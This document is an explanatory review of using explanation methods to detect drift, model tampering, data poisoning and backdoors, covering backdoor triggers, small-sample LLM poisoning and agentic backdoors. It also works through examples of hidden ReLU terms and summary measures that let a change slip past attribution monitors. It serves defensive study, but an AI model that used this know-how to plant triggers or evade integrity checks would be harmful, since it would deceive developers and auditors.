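# Explanation methods as detectors of model change and data poisoning in deep networks

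## What an explanation-based check does

Explanation methods are techniques for finding which parts of the input, human-recognisable concepts or training examples a machine-learning model's output depends on. Developers mostly use them to debug models and justify individual decisions. In an explanation-based check, someone records the explanations of a model they trust, computes explanations again later, and treats a large difference as a sign that the data or the model has changed.

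Measuring accuracy is not enough to catch these problems, partly because it can take days, weeks or months to learn whether a prediction was right, as engineers at Google Cloud point out for fraud detection, lending and online advertising. An attacker can also alter a model so that it behaves perfectly on every ordinary test but badly on a few inputs known only to the attacker. Accuracy on ordinary inputs can't reveal this kind of attack.

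### Parameters, training and depth

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the model, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Once the model is in use, the parameters normally stay fixed until somebody retrains or edits the model.

A linear model multiplies each input feature by one weight and adds up the results. A deep network stacks many such steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the general form as

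f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ( … φ(W¹x + b¹) … ) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

Each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of constants, m is the number of layers (the depth), and φ is a non-linear function applied to every number passing from one layer to the next. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without φ, the layers would reduce to a single linear model. φ lets a deep network represent more complex functions, but it also causes much of the difficulty in explaining the network.

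### The events a check might have to catch

Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives, or in how those inputs relate to the correct answers. For example, a lender's applicants may get poorer in a recession, or fraudsters may switch tactics. The model's parameters stay the same. Some papers, such as *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026), use the term only for changes in the inputs.

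Model change is any change in a model's parameters. Most of it is routine, since developers retrain on fresh data, fine-tune (train briefly again) for a new task or compress a model to run on cheaper hardware. Tampering is model change intended to make the model misbehave. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this model poisoning and finds it mostly in systems where many participants send updates to a shared model and in supply chains, where a supplier hands over a model with something malicious inside.

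In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training examples, and the developer produces the harmful parameters by training on them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an old example involving SpamBayes, a simple statistical spam filter. An attacker can fill messages labelled as spam with words from legitimate email, and the retrained filter then gives legitimate email a higher spam score.

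A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or mark chosen by the attacker. NIST's example is a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier output the attacker's chosen label. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses τ for the function that inserts the trigger and y_t for the attacker's target. The attacker wants the model to return y_t on τ(x) and keep its normal performance on the clean input x, which contains no trigger or planted signal. NIST adds that a trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would find it by accident.

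Data poisoning and backdoors overlap, but either can occur without the other. The SpamBayes attack poisons training data without using a trigger. Backdoors usually come from poisoned data, but an attacker with access to a trained model can write one directly into its parameters. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, name both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) as ways to make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

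Poisoning can require very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that paired a trigger phrase with random text. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise when the training data included 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A trigger can also be ordinary language rather than an odd string of characters. The test models in *ToxScreen* (2026) include some that respond to a stated year, to a politician's name that never occurs in the training data, or to a prompt in Gen-Z slang.

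Ordinary testing is a poor defence against backdoors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survived all the later, clean stages that turn a raw language model into an agent. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the poisoned models matched the clean one at every stage and produced the malicious output in 0.0% of samples. To find such a model without knowing the trigger, a check needs something besides the model's answers on clean inputs, and an explanation is one candidate.

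### Three families of explanation

Feature attribution scores each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, by its contribution to an output. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that used the snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. For one of its predictions, feature attribution should give the snow high scores and the animal low scores. This exposes the snow as a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The crudest way to get such scores is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the output falls.

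Most of the experiments on deep networks use gradients instead. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define the usual ones:

- The input gradient, ∂S/∂x, is the rate at which the model's score S changes when each feature changes by a very small amount.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their explanations, which gives a less speckled picture.
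- Integrated gradients start from a baseline input, often a black image, average the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input, and multiply by the difference between the two. The scores then add up to the difference in output.
- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, so it leaves out evidence against the output.

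Shapley values, a further option, split the output among the features by a rule from game theory.

No attribution method gives the one true explanation of a prediction. Wang and colleagues point out that an attribution splits a single number, the prediction, into one number per feature, and infinitely many splits have the same total. Two methods can therefore disagree about an unchanged model. Explanations compared over time must use the same method and settings, or the comparison will reflect differences between those instead of changes in the model.

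Concept activation measures how far an output depends on a concept that no single pixel represents. The user defines the concept with examples. Suppose a hospital worries that its skin-cancer classifier relies on the rulers that doctors lay beside suspicious moles. It collects photographs with and without rulers, finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, and measures whether the cancer score rises as the activity moves in that direction. The method can test only the concepts that users think to define.

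Training-data attribution scores training examples by their effect on an output. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one example, retrains the model, and measures how the prediction changes. If the poisoned SpamBayes filter has blocked a legitimate email, the attacker's messages should ideally score highest. Retraining once per example is impractical for a large model, so many later methods approximate leave-one-out with less computation (Zhang, Han et al., 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*). The best known is the influence function, a formula that estimates the effect of removing or reweighting an example without retraining.

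### The check as a procedure

The check has the same five steps for every family of explanation methods: choosing a set of inputs, computing the explanation for each, comparing the result with a reference explanation from a trusted model or period, applying a threshold to the difference, and acting if the difference crosses it.

Amazon's cloud division sells this as a product, though it closed the service to new customers in July 2026. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives an invented example about college admissions. On the training data, the features have average attributions of 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for the grade average and 0.05 for class rank. On live data the order has reversed, with class rank first and the SAT last. The comparison takes each feature's training attribution, divides it by the base-2 logarithm of one plus its position in the live ranking,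 and adds up:

0.05/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.70/2 ≈ 0.72

The same sum with the features in their original order is 1.04, so the score is 0.72/1.04, or 0.69. A score of 1 means an identical ranking. The service raises an alert when the score is below 0.90, so this change triggers one.

If only the SAT and the grade average trade places in that formula, the score is 0.93 and there is no alert, even though the most important feature has lost its position. If every live attribution shrinks to a tenth of its size and the order holds, the score is a perfect 1. The choice of comparison and threshold determines which changes count. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes a check that runs every 24 hours, computes a separate statistical distance for each feature, and sends an email when a feature crosses the threshold, which is 0.3 by default. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi,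 2025) compares two versions of a model by subtracting one attribution from the other. The paper tests this only on small classical models, where five cosmetic changes to the settings left the ten most important features unchanged.

A check can miss a harmful change or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and both can be frequent if explanations do not track harm closely. Ozechi gives reasons to expect that they may not. An explanation can change while the model detects fraud as well as before, and the ranked features can stop reflecting how the model decides even though detection has not worsened. Google Cloud's list of common causes of attribution change includes some that may deserve investigation but are not attacks, such as seasonal shifts in who uses a product and changes in how a company logs its data.

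The reference explanation deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. For detecting drift, a reference is easy to get from the launch period. For detecting tampering, it can come from the version before the tampering, if someone kept it. But if an attacker poisoned the data before the first training run, no clean version of the model ever existed, and a later comparison will find perfect agreement because the reference already contains the problem.

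### The case where the check works

Adebayo and colleagues use the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to show what it means for an explanation to depend on a model's parameters. The model's input gradient is its weights, (w₁, w₂), for every input. SmoothGrad gives the same result because it averages gradients that are all identical.

For example, a trusted linear model with weights 2 and −1 has the gradient (2, −1) at every input. If an attacker changes the second weight to 4, the gradient becomes (2, 4), so comparing the gradients at any single input detects the change.

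The gradient can reveal a change that does not show up in predictions on clean data. Suppose x₂ is zero in all clean data and the attacker plans to use x₂ = 1 as the trigger. Both models compute 2x₁ on clean data, so their predictions are identical, but their outputs differ by 5 on the trigger. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) uses this construction to prove that two models can match on accuracy, calibration and every other measure that depends only on inputs, labels and outputs from the test distribution, and still differ by any chosen amount in their gradients and in their behaviour after deployment. No monitor that uses those predictions alone can tell the two models apart better than chance. The result does not require x₂ to be exactly zero. When the hidden feature varied a little on clean data, a prediction-based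 measure of reliability moved by less than 0.005, while the gap between the explanations stayed near 0.4.

Even on a linear model, whether the check detects an attack depends on the explanation method. Integrated gradients score each feature as its weight times its difference from the baseline. If x₂ is zero in both the input and the baseline, its score is zero before and after the attack, so the check misses any change in its weight. Replacing x₂ with zero and measuring the change in output fails for the same reason.

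### What a deep network lacks

The theorem proves that predictions are not enough. It does not prove that gradients are, and one ReLU is sufficient to break the linear example. Let the attacker leave both weights alone and add a term:

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 10 · max(0, x₂ − 5)

When x₂ is below 5, the new term and its slope are both zero, so the predictions match the trusted model's and the gradient is still (2, −1). At x₂ = 6 the output is 10 too high and the gradient is (2, 9), but a check run only on clean inputs never computes that gradient. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, while the gradient of a ReLU network depends on which units are active. In a one-layer image network that Adebayo and colleagues work through, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine units around it are active. Networks with many layers have far more combinations of active units, so the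 choice of inputs, which doesn't matter for a linear model, determines what the check can find.

A linear model that minimises squared error also has one best solution, provided that every feature varies independently in the training data. (The attack on x₂ was hard to notice because the data did not meet this condition. When x₂ is always zero, any value of w₂ fits equally well.) If the condition holds, retraining on the same data returns the same weights, so a changed gradient means that somebody changed the data or the model. Deep networks lack this guarantee because training starts from random numbers and can end in many different settings that fit the data about equally well. Two runs without tampering can therefore give different gradients for the same image. The threshold has to be higher than this ordinary variation, so a small malicious change can go undetected.

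The third loss concerns training-data attribution. For linear regression, statisticians can calculate exactly how removing one example would change the fitted weights, without retraining. Zhang and colleagues note that influence functions began there and still assume that the training error is convex, like a bowl with one lowest point. A deep network's training error is not convex, so the score an influence function gives a suspicious training example is only an estimate of the effect of retraining without it, and that estimate can be wrong for the examples an attacker planted.

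## Monitoring data drift through feature attributions

Before the correct labels are available, a company can look for data drift in the inputs or the predictions. Monitoring inputs can cause false alarms, because some changes make no difference to the model. Predictions can look normal when changes in several features cancel out. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) proposed monitoring feature attributions instead. They define explanation shift as a difference between the distributions of a model's attributions on its training data and on new data. Because the model stays fixed, the shift can only come from the inputs.

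### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Most of this work uses Shapley values, which game theorists invented to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, give a group of features T the value

v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T] − E[f(X)]

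where E is an average over reference data. This is how far the expected prediction moves when someone learns the values of the features in T and nothing else about the input x. The Shapley value of feature j is then

aⱼ(x) = Σ_T [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

where p is the number of features and the sum runs over every group T that leaves out j. The difference v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) is what j adds to the group. The fraction in front of it is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in T come before j. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over every order in which someone could reveal the features.

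Take the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂, with x₁ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ independently between 1 and 2. The average prediction is 2. For the input (0.9, 1.2) the prediction is 2.1. Learning x₁ raises the expected prediction by 0.4 and learning x₂ lowers it by 0.3, whichever comes first, so the attributions are 0.4 and −0.3. They add up to 0.1, the difference between 2.1 and 2. This always happens with Shapley values and is known as the efficiency property:

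a₁(x) + … + aₚ(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A prediction is the sum of its attributions plus a constant, so if two inputs get different predictions, at least one attribution must also differ. Likewise, if the distribution of attribution vectors is the same across two batches of data, the distribution of predictions must be the same too.

The guarantee applies to the whole vector, not to each attribution separately. Suppose x₁ and x₂ start to rise and fall together. The predictions become more spread out, but each attribution is still the feature minus its training average and keeps the same distribution. A monitor that tests one feature's attributions at a time, like Google Cloud's, would miss the change.

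### What attributions add to inputs and predictions

An explanation shift can also occur when the distribution of predictions doesn't change. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, the two features of f(x) = x₁ + x₂ swap ranges, so that x₁ now lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Their sum keeps the same triangular distribution, which runs from 1 to 3 and peaks at 2. Both attributions used to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but those for x₁ now lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and those for x₂ between −1.5 and −0.5. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was applied to 50,000 samples from each period and detected no difference in the predictions but clear differences in both attributions.

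This alarm works only if the monitor keeps the training averages as the baseline. If it recomputed them on the new data, both attributions would again lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and would no longer reveal the swap. The example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a simple test on either input would have caught the swap.

The main synthetic test in the paper is harder for input monitors. The target is Y = X₁ · X₂ plus a little noise, and the model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. In the training data, the two features are independent and normally distributed. In the new data, they have a correlation of 0.2, but each feature on its own has the same distribution as before. With 50,000 samples from each dataset, KS tests on the two inputs gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, neither of which is significant. The same tests on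 the attributions gave p-values of about 10⁻¹⁵³ and 10⁻¹⁴⁸.

However, monitoring the predictions could have caught this shift. If the model computes exactly x₁x₂, and averages are taken from the training data, each feature's Shapley value is x₁x₂/2. This is half the prediction, so monitoring the attributions is equivalent to monitoring the predictions. Mougan and colleagues also say that prediction tests detect this kind of shift, as do input tests that consider several features jointly.

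Attributions can also prevent false alarms. When the researchers added a third feature unrelated to the target and shifted it by 1, the input test detected drift, but the attributions and predictions did not change. In these examples, an attribution monitor could therefore replace both an input monitor and a prediction monitor while avoiding the input monitor's false alarm. This is useful, but the two ordinary tests together still detected all three changes.

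### Results on real tables of data

To detect explanation shift in practice, Mougan and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old attributions from new ones. They score it by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random new example above a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and a higher value indicates an explanation shift. If the second classifier is linear, its weights also show which features are responsible.

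Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compared drift monitors on US census data. He trained models to predict income, then applied them to data with a growing share of people from an ethnic group absent from the training data. He measured the correlation between each monitor's score and the new group's share. The correlation was 0.98 for the attribution monitor, with both boosted trees and logistic regression, and 0.99 for a plain KS test on the inputs. For a comparison of feature rankings, of the kind AWS used, it was 0.81 with trees and 0.37 with logistic regression.

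These correlations show that a score grows with the shift, but they don't measure how often the monitor would raise an alarm at a given threshold or how often the alarm would be false. The argument for using attributions here is that they help identify the cause of the shift. In another experiment, Mougan Navarro trained a model on Californians in 2014 and compared them with people in California and other places in 2018. California had the smallest explanation shift and Puerto Rico the largest, mainly because of place of birth. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses Shapley values to diagnose the cause of drift in supply-chain forecasting and decide how to repair the model.

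Whether a monitor detects drift can depend on how it summarises the attributions. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to the inputs of tree models and checked whether the most important features and their order changed. On one synthetic dataset, the noise cut a model's AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, but the top five features stayed in the same order. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, strong drift in age and race raised the false positive rate from 37.84% to 70.39% for the protected group and from 10.17% to 36.17% for the privileged group. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group, and age was never among the top five features.

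Zafar and colleagues conclude that attributions can't be used alone to find this kind of drift. Their evidence is strongest against rankings, since they did not test whether the full distribution of attributions had changed. They instead combine attributions with several other monitors, including a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones, but this alternative is unproven. It signaled the need for an audit in every experiment they tabulate, including one on a credit model whose AUC had not changed. They ran no tests on harmless changes, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

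### When only the correct answers change

The formula for v(T) contains the model, the input and the reference data, but not the correct answer. If the inputs keep their distribution and only the correct answers change, a fixed model produces the same distribution of attributions as before, so no statistical test on the attributions can detect the change. Suppose the correct answer used to be x₁ + x₂ and is now x₁ − x₂. A model that computes the old answer is now wrong by 2x₂, but its attributions for any given input are the same as before. Predictions and the network's internal activity have the same limitation, because the model computes both from the input alone.

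Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, show how much damage this can do. They trained boosted trees on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for mental illness. Then they built a simulator of the survey and gradually weakened the link between treatment and workers' answers about whether mental health interfered with work. The input distribution stayed the same, but precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the input monitors gave a reliable warning. They did not run an attribution monitor over time, but by the argument above it could not have done better.

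Fresh labels would reveal the problem if they arrived soon enough. In the same simulation, a monitor that received labels immediately raised an alarm soon after precision began to fall. When the labels arrived a month late, it raised no alarm during the simulated period of about five weeks.

Attributions can still help a team decide what to check. The answer about work had the largest average Shapley value, six times that of the next feature. But importance alone is a rough guide. When Lafrance and colleagues weakened the links for the next four features by up to half, precision did not fall below their limit.

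Attributions from a fixed model can't give warning of a change in the input–output relationship if the full distribution of inputs stays the same. Mougan and colleagues include an example in which the inputs stay the same, the target changes from X₁²X₂ to X₁X₂², and the attributions differ. They get this result by training a second model on the new labels and comparing the two models. A monitor without new labels can't do this, and Mougan Navarro presents the example as a negative result for that reason. Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, hypothesize that attributions may give early warning of drift that alters the input–output relationship but leaves input statistics unchanged. This could be true if the statistics cover one feature at a time, since a new correlation between features can change the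 attributions without changing those statistics.

Another option is to use labels, which make it possible to measure changes in a model's error. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) describes a test for neural networks that looks for changes in the model's risk, meaning its expected error, and relates them to individual features.

### What is lost between trees and deep networks

Mougan and colleagues limit their claims to tabular data and leave images and language as an open question. Image and language settings lack three things that make the method work well on tree-based models.

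The Shapley formula has 2ᵖ⁻¹ groups for each feature, which is 524,288 for a table with 20 columns. For tree models, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values quickly by following the branches of the trees instead of listing the groups. Deep networks in general have no equivalent shortcut, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, so analysts have to sample a small fraction of the groups or use another attribution method. Sampling adds random variation, so the threshold for flagging drift must be higher. Other methods may not have the efficiency property, in which case a changed prediction no longer guarantees a changed attribution.

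The baseline is also less natural for a deep network than for a tree. A tree stores how many training examples went down each branch, so an attribution method can average over the branches in those proportions when a feature is missing. A deep network needs a number in every input position. If the analyst fills the missing pixels of a photograph with black, the black area may itself affect the prediction. Filling them with grey, blur or pixels from other photographs would give different attributions.

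Shifts in attributions are also hard to interpret when the features are pixels, because a pixel does not represent the same thing in every image. The income column in a loan application means the same thing for every applicant, but the pixel in row 40, column 60 may show sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next. Its attributions over a month of photographs therefore combine values for unrelated content.

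A monitor that tracks attributions by node number can report drift in a graph that hasn't changed. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as payments linking transactions, and renumbering the nodes leaves it the same. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) found that renumbering alone changed such a monitor's score by 0.69 on synthetic graphs and 0.83 on real ones. Renumbering had no effect once they grouped edges by how many connections the nodes at each end have. Images and text would need their own groupings.

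### Tests on neural networks

Mougan Navarro tested several models on census data, including a small neural network, with an unseen ethnic group making up half of the new data. The classifiers he used to compare the attributions had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.62 for the network and 0.55 to 0.61 for boosted trees, depending on the type of classifier. The method therefore works about as well for a small network on tabular data as it does for trees. But the inputs are columns with stable meanings, so the test avoids one of the main difficulties of deep networks.

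Szandala and Raczkowski provide a more demanding test, on networks that classify graphs. A second network scores each edge's importance to the classification. Scoring 64 graphs takes 11.8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so computing time is not an obstacle, but the scores are not Shapley values and are not guaranteed to satisfy the efficiency property. The main monitor raises an alarm when groups of edges that were important at the start become less important. A second version checks whether importance moves between groups.

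The researchers wanted to know whether the monitor would raise an alarm before any harm occurred. They had each classifier output a set of possible labels, calibrated to contain the correct one 90% of the time, and treated harm as beginning when that rate started to fall. In the synthetic data, either of two dense clusters of nodes was enough to identify a graph, and most of the simulated drifts degraded one cluster and then the other. A network that can use both clusters should start to rely more on the intact one while its predictions are still correct, which gives the monitor time to raise an alarm.

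When nodes of the first cluster gradually disappeared, the main monitor raised its alarm a median of 13 time steps before the harm, and it was early in 93% of 30 runs. When new nodes rerouted the edges instead, the alarm came 14 steps too late. A harmless change caused no false alarms in 30 runs.

The warning also depended on chance differences between networks trained in the same way. Only 18 of 30 learned to use the second cluster well enough to pass a preset threshold. For those networks, the alarm came 29 steps before the harm when nodes disappeared. For the other 12, the median alarm across the gradual drifts came 3.5 steps after it.

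The worst result came when the researchers slowly added edges to the background of the graph and left both clusters unchanged. The classifier's 90% guarantee failed in all 30 runs, and the main attribution monitor raised no alarms. This drift was plainly visible in the inputs, unlike a change in the correct answers.

Ordinary drift tests did see it. Szandala and Raczkowski used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of examples within each of two samples with the similarity across them:

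MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are old examples, y and y′ are new ones, and k is a measure of similarity. With a suitable k, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. One test applied MMD to the number of connections each node has. Another applied it to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses internally to represent its inputs.

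The table compares the monitors on synthetic graphs and on real Bitcoin transaction data with simulated drift. For the synthetic graphs, each monitor uses the lowest threshold that produced no false alarms on harmless changes. All monitors use the same default threshold on the Bitcoin data.

| Monitor | Median warning, synthetic drifts | Alarms when background edges caused harm | Median warning, Bitcoin | False alarms, Bitcoin |
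|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions: loss of importance | 3 steps | 0% | 27 steps | 0 of 15 |
| Attributions: movement between groups | −0.5 steps | 93% | 30 steps | 3 of 15 |
| MMD on node connections | 8 steps | 100% | 32 steps | 2 of 15 |
| MMD on embeddings | 0 steps | 97% | 30 steps | 3 of 15 |

In the Bitcoin experiment, the researchers first removed highly connected transactions and then made illicit transactions resemble legal ones. The main attribution monitor raised an alarm in all 15 runs with drift and in none of the 15 control runs. This is the best evidence for the monitor, but it is limited, because a difference of two or three false alarms in 15 runs could be due to chance and the researchers did not tune the ordinary tests for this dataset. The monitor's warning also came as early as it did partly because the experiment removed transactions before introducing the imitation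 that caused the harm.

On these results, the plain tests look like the safer choice for a company that wants to catch any harmful drift. An alarm from the main attribution monitor is more specific, because it points to a change in what the model uses, so it is reasonable to run that monitor alongside a plain test but not in place of one. Advocates of attributions stress that they can respond to a shift even if the distribution of the model's scores stays the same. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that MMD on embeddings can do this too, and MMD doesn't require an explanation method.

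The Bitcoin data also contained a real event, the sudden closure of a darknet market. Illicit transactions looked different afterwards, and the network failed to identify them. With a single threshold for all transactions, the classifier's label sets contained the correct label for only 8.3% of illicit transactions after the closure, compared with 93.2% of all transactions. None of the monitors that worked without labels gave a warning. The main attribution monitor was designed to detect a fall in the importance of the original groups of edges, but their importance rose as the classifier failed.

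## Detecting that the model itself has changed

An auditor can detect model change by comparing two models' explanations of the same inputs, whereas drift monitoring tracks changes in the inputs to a fixed model. If the model was not supposed to change, checking a hash of the weight file is simpler and reveals any alteration. Comparing explanations is useful when a developer or supplier delivers a new version whose weights are supposed to differ, and the auditor wants to know whether the update also introduced anything harmful.

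For such a check to work, the explanation must change when the model changes in a way that matters, or the check will miss attacks. The explanation must also stay much the same after routine retraining to avoid constant false alarms. Researchers have mostly studied these two requirements separately, and rarely with security in mind.

### Replacing the parameters with random numbers

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the standard test of the first requirement. They replace a trained network's parameters with random numbers and recompute the explanations. This erases everything the network learned, so an explanation that looks the same afterwards can't depend on what it learned.

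Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down towards the input, re-initialising one more layer at each step until no trained parameters are left. This takes 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Single-layer randomisation re-initialises each layer in turn, leaving all the others as trained. The tests also covered smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

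Four measures compare the explanations before and after the model changes. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, one that keeps the signs of the scores and one that ignores them. This correlation is 1 if two explanations rank the pixels' importance identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The third is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and the fourth compares the directions of edges in the images. Comparing real explanations with random noise gave values within 0.005 of zero on all four measures, so a high value indicates a resemblance.

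The input gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps together. The explanations from these two methods did not change at any step of the cascade, on any network or dataset, and barely changed when the researchers re-initialised a single layer. The researchers also applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, and the explanation was virtually indistinguishable from that of the same network with random weights.

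Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model. In a convolutional network, units around an edge activate differently from units in a uniform area, even if the weights are random. An explanation can therefore trace a bird's outline convincingly without containing anything the network learned about birds.

For integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the unsigned correlation stayed high and the bird remained visible in the attribution map. An auditor would have caught the change by comparing the signed attributions, but not by looking at the maps.

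The second test shuffles the training labels instead of randomising the parameters. A network trained until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels did no better than guessing on new images. Its gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM explanations differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Its guided backpropagation explanations also differed, but they still gave positive scores to most of each digit, so they looked plausible even though the network had learned nothing useful.

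### How the measure of similarity affects the verdict

Researchers disagreed early on about the result for integrated gradients. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded *Sanity Checks*, reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis.

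Comparing a network's explanations before and after its weights change can overstate their similarity if the comparison includes pixels whose scores cannot change. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network's weights, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. For example, two vectors of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped from nearly 1.0 to about 0.4.

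The remaining correlation of 0.4 also had little to do with the network. Integrated gradients multiply an averaged gradient by the input, which is the same before and after randomisation. Even two sets of random numbers have a correlation of 0.424 when both are multiplied by the same digit image and their signs are ignored. The other choice was to drop the signs, and when Sundararajan and Taly restored them, the correlation fell to 0.0. They concluded only that the experiment had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy.

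In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised explanations for Inception. For BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the median similarity after randomisation was close to zero with or without the multiplication. They suggest that this is because a language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and the positive and negative scores for those numbers tend to cancel when added into one score per word. A monitor's settings for images may therefore not suit text.

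Cosine similarity, another popular measure, can be even more misleading. Suppose an explanation gives three image patches the scores 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and after a model change the scores are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The cosine similarity is 0.99, although the most important patch is now the least important and the rank correlation is −0.5. Any two maps of positive, fairly even scores will have a high cosine similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real case in an image network with a built-in explanation. After full randomisation removed all the trained weights, the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, so a monitor based on it could have missed the change.

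### The dispute over what the tests prove

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the results depend on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so an explanation of a trained network should highlight the digit, and an explanation of a random network may well highlight it too. If the two explanations match, the cause could be the task rather than the explanation method.

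They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on only part of the image. In one, some images of digits had an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different pictures for trained and random networks. In the espresso and baboon image, it marked both halves for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. By this standard, guided backpropagation passes as well as the plain gradient.

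The evidence consists of example pictures rather than similarity scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation's explanations depend on the model's parameters in some tasks. This is little help to someone monitoring a deployed model, who can't choose the task. Yona and Greenfeld agree that the difference between the trained and random models' explanations is approximately zero on ordinary MNIST images with the ordinary task. If a deployed model's inputs are like these, the check will miss the change, whether the cause is the explanation method or the task.

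Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a different problem, which is that noise gets the best scores. For two patches A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the explanations are noise, the covariance is about zero and the second fraction is small. An explanation method that returned random numbers would therefore look highly sensitive to the model's parameters. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, which accounts for part of their success.

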